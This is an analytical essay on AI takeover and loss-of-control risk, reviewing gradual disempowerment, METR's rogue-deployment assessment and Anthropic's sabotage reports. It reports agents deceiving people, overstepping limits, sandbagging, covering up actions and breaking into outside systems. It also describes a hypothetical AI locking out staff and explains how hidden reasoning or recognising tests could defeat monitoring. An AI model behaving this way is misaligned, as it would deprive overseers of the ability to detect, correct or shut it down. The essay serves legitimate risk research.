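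| Lawful accumulation | AIs can outcompete people in business and politics | The law or the AIs' owners let them control wealth | AIs need goals that wealth would serve, but no wish to overthrow anyone |
| Human seizure of power | AIs can do the work of soldiers and officials | Some people have command of the AIs | The people need a motive, but the AIs don't |

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these routes. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company, and because these systems can't run without people. It is easy to overlook how much the second reason matters, because it has always been true.

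When you buy a cup of coffee, you rely on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who work for money, and you can pay them because somebody pays you for your work. Wages have made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AIs did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

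Governments rely on people for taxes. Some governments funded mainly by oil can be less responsive to their citizens, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be too. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, but AIs could keep spreading one that was terrible for humans.

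Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks to almost nothing. In the absolute form, they struggle to get food and housing because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could be enough for humanity to lose its future, and people might be too comfortable to notice.

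Gradual loss of control doesn't require any AI to misbehave. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked, and so be practically PS-aligned, while society drifted away from what people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this process as unintentional, with no single defining event. Preventing it would therefore largely involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

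Kulveit and colleagues argue that people won't just stop, because companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't. Solving one problem can also make another worse. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income, it prevents poverty but makes people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include only feedback that makes things worse, and assume that people would not react to their own decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects the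 United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt but think AI-powered police might predict and prevent it. In the past, people did resist the machines, but Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, and the machines stayed. Resistance therefore seems likely, but it may not succeed. The stronger objection is probably that countries differ, because disempowerment has to reach nearly everyone. A few large countries would be enough to prevent it if they kept humans in charge and stayed strong enough to defend themselves.

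The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly theoretical. The share of income paid as wages has long been stable, which shows how much the economy has depended on workers, but doesn't show that this dependence is ending.

### Passive loss of control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) reviews the many meanings of "loss of control". Besides active loss of control, it includes a passive kind, taken from the first International AI Safety Report, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

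Suppose the staff at a data centre approve every change the AI system recommends, because it has been right for two years. After a while they stop reading the recommendations. The engineers who understood the cooling retire, and the company doesn't replace them. Now nobody can run the site without the system, even though it never locked anyone out.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, losing control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That could be true of this data centre even though the system has no hidden goals. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can become dangerous while every part of it works as intended.

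Passive loss is usually small and reversible. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) mentions people who let an AI plan a hike and got stranded on a dangerous mountain. A company could recover by hiring new engineers, at some expense. For passive loss to disempower humanity, it would have to happen in most of the institutions that matter and leave nobody with the skills or authority to reverse it.

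A passive takeover can be fast. A government might hand its air defences to an AI during a crisis and lose meaningful oversight within a day. Barrett and colleagues treat speed separately, on a range from a quick, decisive takeover to a slow accumulation of weaknesses.

### Deliberate handover

People might also give up control on purpose. Voters could correctly decide that AIs make better judges and ministers than humans do. This might be disempowerment without being a catastrophe, especially if people made the choice with the full knowledge that Carlsmith asks for.

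The most important factor is whether people could later reverse their decision to give AIs power. A country that lets AIs run its economy but can take the job back at the next election has only delegated power. But the right to take it back could become a formality. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who officially make every decision but depend on AIs to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

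Competition can also lead companies, through a series of voluntary choices, to an outcome nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate their own work and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because the deals go through faster. Eventually these companies no longer need humans as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to keep people safe.

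### Lawful accumulation of power

An AI could gain power by getting rich legally. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal would let AIs own property outright.

Suppose AIs own 1% of the world's wealth and increase their holdings by 20% a year, while human wealth grows by 5% a year. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth then rises by about 14% a year, so AIs will own half of all wealth after about 34 years. Nobody will have taken anything from people, who will be about five times richer by then.

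Groups of humans have lost power to other groups in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Aristocrats could still benefit by investing in factories or marrying into the families that owned them. People might likewise buy shares in AI companies, but those shares would protect them only while courts and governments enforced their rights.

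This is the only one of the five routes where an AI's goals still matter. The AI has to want something that more wealth would help it get, and keep reinvesting instead of stopping when it has enough. But inhibitions against lying, hacking and violence wouldn't stop it, because it wouldn't need to do any of those things. It also wouldn't be misaligned if its owners had told it to make the business grow.

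### Humans who seize power with AI

The last route requires people who want power for themselves. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or join a coup. Obedient AIs in those jobs would remove that check, and a small group could then rule without much support from anyone else.

The AIs could be weaker than APS systems, since people can do the planning and understand the value of power. Whoever is in command gives the AIs their opportunity. A general may already have legitimate access to everything needed, so stronger passwords won't help. Requiring several people to authorise the most dangerous actions might help, so that no small group can act alone.

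Controlling the AIs' goals doesn't help much either if it means making them do whatever their operators say. An AI that refused to help with a coup would make this route harder, but its refusal would also limit human control.

### Is the separation incomplete?

If humanity can lose its power by these routes without any AI wanting it, then dividing the risk into capability, opportunity and motive leaves some of it out. Even if researchers proved that no AI has a motive to seize power, they would have ruled out only a deliberate takeover.

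The reply is that the division was meant only for that one route. Carlsmith says at the start that his report is about "a very specific type of worry", and his estimate excludes cases where AIs empower the wrong people, as well as catastrophes from misalignment that don't involve power-seeking. These exclusions don't make the estimate faulty, but it would be a mistake to treat it as covering all the risk from AI.

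This reply successfully defends the division but narrows the conclusions. A low probability of takeover doesn't imply a low probability of disempowerment, because other routes could also lead to it and need separate estimates.

The routes also affect one another, so those estimates can't simply be added to the first. If AIs gradually come to run power stations, banks and armies, a system that wants power will have far more opportunity to seize it. An attempt that would have required breaking into thousands of organisations might then require only that the AIs already working there stop following orders. If developers respond by making AIs more obedient, an AI takeover becomes less likely, but AIs in the army also become less likely to refuse a general's orders to seize power.

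## How risk assessments test each part

Researchers can't directly test whether AI systems could disempower humanity, so the risk assessments of 2025 and 2026 examine smaller events that might come before a takeover, such as an AI agent tampering with safety research or running unnoticed on its developer's computers. For each event, assessors ask whether current systems could cause it, whether they would try, and whether anyone would stop them.

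### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, applied the three parts most directly. It covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), along with private information about how staff used and monitored the agents.

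METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In the data centre, the system might start extra copies of itself on spare machines at night and give them work that nobody asked for. The staff still run the site and could switch the copies off if they noticed them.

METR considered the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt such actions) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the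 company had made shutting it down a high priority.

METR assessed means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about what their agents did at work. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, asks an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing the source code. Agents completed versions of this task that would take a person weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. A rogue deployment needs those skills to survive a search, so METR had reason to doubt that the agents could stay hidden, despite their impressive engineering.

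To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how much it had done to avoid getting caught. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

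This is evidence of a motive for a rogue deployment, which requires much less than a motive for takeover does. An agent that is failing at a task might start unauthorised copies of itself just to get the task done, without having any long-term goal.

Most of the evidence on opportunity was about whether people would notice a model's harmful plans or behaviour. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so anyone reading it had a good chance of spotting a plan. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied and METR found weaknesses in them. METR thought it would be very hard for the models of that time to exploit these weaknesses, because their written reasoning would reveal the attempt.

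That last reassurance comes from how the models work, not from restrictions the companies had imposed. A model that could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down would have more opportunity at every company that used it, even if the model's permissions stayed the same.

### How far a rogue deployment is from a takeover

A small rogue deployment succeeds only within the company, which can still correct it. METR concluded that, as of March 2026, correction would probably work once the company tried hard. Even if a rogue deployment survived, the AI would have to find money, machines and helpers outside the company, and then resist everyone who wanted to shut it down.

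A rogue deployment that starts inside an AI company is worrying because agents there help build the next model. Anthropic examines eight pathways in its risk reports and treats them all as intermediate outcomes that could set up a later catastrophe. They include a persistent rogue deployment, an AI poisoning the training data of future models, and an AI leaving hidden flaws in code for those models to exploit.

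METR's conclusion that agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" doesn't include a probability, so it could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance. The conclusion describes what agents could have done, and METR didn't report finding a rogue deployment.

METR acknowledges that any company could drop out silently before approving the release of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed these changes only where it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't important to the assessment, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. A commenter on METR's summary concluded that this relationship matters more to the evaluator than the evaluation does to the company.

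METR stands by its findings. Most of these limits would make the report understate the risk, so the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is probably more reliable than the finding that robust ones were infeasible.

### Huang and colleagues' score

METR combined its evidence by judgement, while Huang and colleagues try to calculate a number from the three parts: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They divide these into 13 aspects, which they measure with 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks.

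Motive has five aspects: exploring beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI's interests over people's, and sycophancy. Capability covers acting autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Monitoring evasion covers awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage. Each factor gets a score, and the three scores are multiplied:

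loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Huang and colleagues multiply the scores for capability, evasion and motive because they think the risk is high only when all three factors are present. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. A model that scores 0.5 on all three gets 0.125. A model that scores 0.9 on capability and evasion but 0.1 on motive gets 0.081, so it ranks as less dangerous despite being much more skilled.

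To see whether the score predicts anything, they tested 13 models on 400 cases, 20 in each of 20 simulated scenarios. In some scenarios, a model could undermine rival agents or pursue a hidden objective while appearing to obey. In others, several models could work together to get around a restriction. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the risky objective and the monitor, an older model called GPT-4.1, didn't catch it.

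The models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their average failure rates, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Across individual models and scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the averages but only 32% in individual scenarios. The score is therefore a much better guide to which models fail more often overall than to where a particular model will fail.

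The sample of 13 models is also small. If the models were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 0.84 would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of them are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The results show that failure rates depend on more than capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. They also found that Qwen models became more capable when they reasoned before answering, but their misaligned motives also became stronger. If a change raises both scores by 20%, the overall score rises by 44%.

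### What the correlation can and can't support

Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one aspect of motive, one of capability and one of evasion. They can use the scores for those same three aspects to predict failures in that scenario. They also define failure as completing a harmful objective without getting caught, which is close to a combination of capability and evasion.

The score should predict failures under these conditions, because the longer test combines the same elements that the separate tests measure. The correlation shows that short, separate tests can predict the longer test's results, which is useful to a developer who can't run the longer test on every version of a model. The correlation is much weaker evidence about when people will actually lose control of an AI system, because nobody has any cases of that to compare with the scores.

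The third factor also measures the model's skill more than its circumstances. The same monitor reviewed the record of each model's actions after the model had finished, so a model would get the same evasion score in a sealed laboratory as at a bank that had given it an administrator's password. Changing the leaked password at the data centre would make the company safer without changing the system's score.

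The conditions in the International AI Safety Report 2026 are better in this respect because one of them is about the system's environment, so an assessor can find the same model dangerous at one company and fairly safe at another. But the report lists the conditions without a score, so the assessor still has to judge how much each one matters.

Circumstances are also hard to assess from outside. Most outside evaluators have tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Such tests reveal little about how a developer uses its models internally. GovAI's researchers recommend giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine how a company monitors its agents, which permissions it gives them and how well it has aligned its models. The first two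 are mostly questions about opportunity.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has assessed its own models several times since 2025, and METR has reviewed much of the work. The reports show how a developer argues from the parts to an overall rating, and how that argument changes as its models improve.

The first of these assessments was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It found a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by these models would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, whose essay imagined 300 million AI copies working together, co-wrote the report.

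The pilot report rested on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially ones that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work; it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic (2025) thought this gave strong reassurance about harms that would require long, reliable and undetected work, but less about one-off actions. A system that makes frequent mistakes might still do something harmful in a single step.

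In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low but only "mostly" agreed with the second and third claims, because a model might not need complex reasoning to behave badly. People, for example, can flatter their boss for years without consciously deciding to. METR thought it possible but unlikely that Opus 4 was doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that wouldn't show up in what it wrote.

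By early 2026, Anthropic was putting motive first. For Claude Opus 4.6, it argued that the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that tests had found no evidence of any, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. Its last argument was that the model's abilities were limited.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again supported the overall rating, "very low but not negligible", but rated its agreement with the claim about hiding goals as "uncertain". It had two main objections. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as tests, and it had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do autonomously. The main evidence for this limit was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR didn't trust to catch worrying new abilities.

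METR said it would have been less confident in the low rating if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January, during one of the misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company missed the case in its first search, of about 141,000 records. It then searched about 481 million records, selected more widely, and found nothing else as serious. The break-in doesn't contradict METR's statement, since it happened in a test rather than in public use, but it shows that an incident can go undetected for months.

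### What a "very low" rating measures

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rates the risk of sabotage, not of AI takeover, as "very low but not negligible". In sabotage, an AI with powerful affordances inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely.

Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. The catastrophe could therefore remain unlikely even if the sabotage succeeded completely.

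Sabotage in this sense doesn't always require a motive either. Anthropic counts cases where AIs pursue dangerous goals all the time, where they do so only in some situations, and where they make innocent mistakes when a lot is at stake. An assessment limited to takeover would leave out the mistakes.

Anthropic's estimate of sabotage risk also depends heavily on AIs' capability and access, apart from their motives. The company would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if AIs couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. It would consider serious sabotage highly plausible if AIs routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though the exact likelihood would depend on the AIs' goals and on monitoring.

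In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's argument also now relied on a narrower weakness in its models. In 2025, its leading claim was that the model was unreliable at complex work in general. The first claim in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on.

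Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that shows up in most situations but has gone unnoticed. If they did, it thinks the resulting harm would be only "somewhat likely" to be prevented. The case for low risk therefore depends on the models not having such misalignment, and the evidence for that depends on their being unable to hide it. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

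Outside scrutiny of this argument has been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and the three METR researchers didn't change their conclusions.

### How long "not capable enough" lasts

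All these assessments include statements that the systems of the time couldn't do certain things. Such statements go out of date quickly, so anyone quoting one needs to check its date.

| Date | What the assessor thought systems couldn't do | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work | In February 2026, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours |
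| February 2026 | Anthropic: Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research and development in key fields | In November, METR thought that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research |
| March 2026 | METR: agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust | METR expected this to change substantially within months. In November, it found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly |

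The November judgement about Anthropic's July models comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. An early warning threshold concerns capability, so a company can cross one while its goals and safeguards remain good enough to prevent disaster.

None of the later evidence shows that the earlier statements were wrong when the assessors made them. The March conclusion is the hardest to update. METR doubted that agents could make a rogue deployment robust because the agents were bad at stealth and at predicting opponents, but the rapid improvement that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November was in abilities relevant to AI research. Better programming probably helps an agent hide, but the two skills may not improve at the same rate. METR tentatively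 planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. Until a new assessment tests stealth directly, the March conclusion is a poor guide to December's models.

### When a motive hides a capability

An AI system's capability, motive and opportunity can each distort the measurement of the others. So far, assessors have mostly treated them as things they can measure one at a time, the way an engineer can test a bridge's steel and concrete separately.

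A system with a motive to seize power may hide its capability by deliberately underperforming on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments described in the safety report, models scored lower when high scores would lead to restrictions.

In 2025, Anthropic argued that pretending to be unreliable would be a bad strategy for a scheming model, because people would use the model less and give it less access, so it would have fewer chances to do harm. METR disagreed, arguing that a model might prefer to avoid alarming anyone, or to mislead researchers about the long-term trend, while it waited for a better chance or a more capable successor.

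Both are right about some situations. A data-centre system that acts stupid never gets the administrator's password, but one that acts too clever may lead the company to call in a security team. Its best strategy would be to look skilled at the work people want done while hiding its skill at tasks that frighten them. That would be hard to do consistently, and harder still if developers trained it to do its best on the frightening tasks. METR pointed out that Anthropic hadn't shown its training did this. For example, the training might have made Opus 4 more reliable at short tasks but still able to underperform on long ones.

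Evidence that a model has no dangerous goals is convincing only if the model is too weak to hide them, so the same clean test result becomes weaker evidence as models get better at concealment. This is why Anthropic has started to assess concealment as a capability in its own right. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only some customers could use, has separate sections on opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

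Anthropic didn't believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. But it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively covered up what they did. Researchers caught those cases, which suggests the model wasn't very good at concealment, but they can't know how many they missed.

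A risk assessment can also infer a model's goals from those of an older model. If a model too weak to deceive anyone has good goals, and its successor comes from similar training, then the successor probably has good goals too. Anthropic used this argument for Opus 4.6, citing its similarity to Opus 4.5. METR thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for the comparison to offer strong reassurance. The argument gets weaker as the improvement from one model to the next gets larger.

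### Good behaviour without a real opportunity

A system that has no chance of taking over may behave well whatever its goals are. Bostrom described the extreme version of this in *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. In his scenario, a weak AI cooperates because that gets it released and trusted, and it cooperates better as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating without warning.

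The data-centre system that needed an 80% chance of success would behave well until it had that chance. If the company gave the system more access after each year of good behaviour, the added access would bring it closer to the point where it would try to lock out the staff.

The obvious objection is that an AI would presumably deceive people badly before it could deceive them well, and people would notice. The incidents in METR's collection fit this objection quite well, since agents in early 2026 did lie and overreach, and their developers often found out. But those agents were mostly trying to finish tasks, and an agent with long-term goals would have more reason to wait.

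### When a system recognises the test

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, in which case the results are a poor guide to its normal behavior. Researchers call this ability to detect tests "evaluation awareness."

As a simplified example, suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous goal, that a test exposes 90% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it as a test, and that harmless models always pass. If no model recognises the test, a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%.

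Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave perfectly when they do. The test exposes 90% of the remaining 20%, or 18% of all dangerous models, so 82% of them pass. Among models that pass, the share that is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.82) / (0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 8.4%

The test has become almost worthless, although its results look better. An assessor who doesn't know how often models recognise the test can't tell whether a pass means 1% or 8%.

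A model that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude models attacked real companies partly because they believed they were in a simulation. A model that makes this mistake might be more dangerous in reality than its developers expect. There is also the opposite problem, that a model that behaves badly in a test it considers fake might be more careful in reality. Making tests more realistic helps with both problems, but METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise even freshly generated scenarios as artificial.

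METR's Frontier Risk Report gave little weight to benchmarks of motive and staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on incidents METR had collected, including cheating in METR's own tests. Huang and colleagues rely on such benchmarks for their motive score and count situational awareness under a separate factor, monitoring evasion. If a model recognises the motive tests and behaves well, its motive score falls, and multiplying by a higher evasion score may not make up for that. For instance, if awareness raises the evasion score from 0.6 to 0.8 but lets the model lower its motive score from 0.6 to 0.2, the product falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and the more deceptive model looks safer.

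Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether AI systems would try to seize control as they grow more powerful. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has improved a model's goals or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks. That seems right about benchmarks, but records of ordinary work are harder to game. A model that treated everything it does as a test would have to behave well nearly all the time, which is most of what people want from it. However, such records still don't include any occasion on which the model could have taken over.

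### First critical tries

Carlsmith calls the first occasions on which AI systems really could take over if they chose to "first critical tries." People can't learn from failure on those occasions in the usual way, because a failure would leave them without the power to correct it. Every earlier test differs from a critical try in at least one important way, because the AI didn't have a real chance of taking over.

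A takeover could involve more than one AI system. Several might succeed together when none could alone, or many might seek power separately at about the same time. An assessor who clears each system individually could therefore miss the first critical try.

Testing is still useful. Before anyone landed on the Moon, Apollo 10's crew flew the lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. Engineers had tested nearly everything except the landing. AI developers can likewise test skills, permissions and responses to smaller temptations, and correct what goes wrong. The comparison is limited because an AI system may have a reason to behave differently when it has a real opportunity to take over.

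Not every AI system has to face a critical try. A company can decide not to give a system enough access to make a takeover possible, or wait to do so until it has better evidence about the system's goals. A small rogue deployment, of the kind METR considered plausible, is not a critical try. If one had started in March 2026, the company could probably have found it, shut it down and studied what its agents had been trying to do.

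## Turning the steps into one probability

No test gives an AI a real chance to take over, so anyone estimating the probability of takeover has to rely on judgement. In 2021, Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results.

### Carlsmith's six premises

All six premises are about what happens by 2070. They use two terms from earlier. APS systems have advanced capability, plan, and understand the value of power. A system has practical PS-alignment if it doesn't seek power in unintended ways on any input it actually receives.

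| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product | Closest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Capability |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | Opportunity |
| 3. Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Mostly motive |
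| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | Motive, opportunity and some success |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | Disempowerment |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The value of the outcome |

Written out in full, the calculation is

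0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%.

Premise 5 is the step at which humanity is disempowered. Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates for premises 1 through 5 gives about 5.4%, a twelfth of his 65% for premise 1 alone. If premise 1 is true, the probability of disempowerment by 2070 rises to 5.4 ÷ 65, or about 8%. This figure still depends on the deadline, since APS systems that first became affordable in 2069 would have only a year to disempower anyone. Carlsmith says that a later deadline would raise his estimate.

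The 65% comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He doesn't defend the forecast in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. His main doubt about premise 2 is that collections of specialised programs might do nearly all the useful work without forming an APS system.

He finds premise 3 harder to estimate. He expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but is much less sure how difficult it would be to make a system behave well on the inputs it actually receives. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if it had a particular set of incentives and avoided detection by people looking for such deception.

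If premises 2 and 3 are both true, people are probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use, so premise 4 goes back up to 65%. The other 35% mainly covers worlds where people respond well to early warnings, where the systems have limited skills or short-term goals, or where companies and governments avoid such a harmful mistake.

### How firm is the 5%?

Carlsmith says his probability estimate is not very stable. When he multiplied low and high estimates for the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

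Someone who says 50% where Carlsmith says 40% would hardly seem to disagree with him, but several differences of that size in the same direction change the final probability a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises it from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%.

Carlsmith also has more general doubts. The whole story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such forecasts usually turn out wrong. He talks about AI risk mostly with people who already worry about it. He gives numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" would make it harder for others to see where they disagree with him.

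### Where the premises don't match the four parts

Premises 1 and 5 correspond fairly well to capability and disempowerment. Premise 2 belongs mostly under opportunity, since an AI system gets most of its access from people who want to use it. Premise 6 is a value judgement and matches none of the four parts.

Premise 3 covers more than motive. Carlsmith notes that practical PS-alignment also depends on a system's capabilities and circumstances, such as whether a company leaks its passwords, so his 40% for this premise is not the probability that AI systems will want power.

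Suppose two readers both accept the 40%. One expects developers to get the objectives badly wrong but to be careful with access. The other expects decent objectives but careless security. If someone invents a training method that reliably gives systems the right objectives, the first reader should cut the number sharply, while the second has less reason to change it. You couldn't predict this difference from their answers to premise 3.

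Premise 3 also only compares how hard it is to build aligned and misaligned systems, so it could be true even if every developer made the extra effort to build aligned ones. Premise 4 covers whether developers do so, whether systems encounter inputs that trigger misaligned behaviour, and how much damage follows. Opportunity therefore affects premises 2, 3 and 4, and no single factor in the product can be isolated as "opportunity".

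This makes it easy to count the same reason for optimism twice. Carlsmith counts responses to early warnings mainly under premise 4, and the chance that the world "gets its act together" after a trillion dollars of damage under premise 5. A reader who lowers both probabilities because "people will notice and react" needs to have a different reaction in mind for each.

### Two worlds and three steps

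The probabilities in such a product have to be conditional on the earlier steps, and people can easily underestimate how much this matters when one hidden fact affects every step.

Suppose a disaster takes three steps: a company releases a dangerous system, the system tries to seize power, and people fail to stop it. Suppose also that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and nobody knows which. Each step has a probability of 0.9 in the careless world and 0.1 in the careful one. Within either world, the steps are independent.

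Taken alone, each step looks like a coin toss:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Someone who treats the steps as independent will multiply three of these and get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. To get the right answer, work out the chance of disaster in each world and take the average:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 36.5%

The shortcut gives about a third of the true risk. With six steps, it would give 1.6% when the true figure is 26.6%.

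Multiplication still works if each number takes the earlier steps into account. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, we are probably in the careless world, with a probability of 0.9, so the second step has a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If both happen, the probability of the careless world rises to about 0.988, and the third step has a probability of about 0.89. The product is

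0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5%

which matches the average over the two worlds. The later numbers look overconfident to anyone who hasn't imagined the earlier steps actually happening.

Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so he hasn't made the arithmetical mistake. He does say that his method may be biased because it's hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true. It's hard to say how much this affected his estimates.

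One step can also make the next less likely. In a reply to a reviewer, published in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before humans stop it by turning off the whole internet. He can easily imagine this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb one another's large computing clusters. Full disempowerment would then be less likely than if people had learned nothing from the damage.

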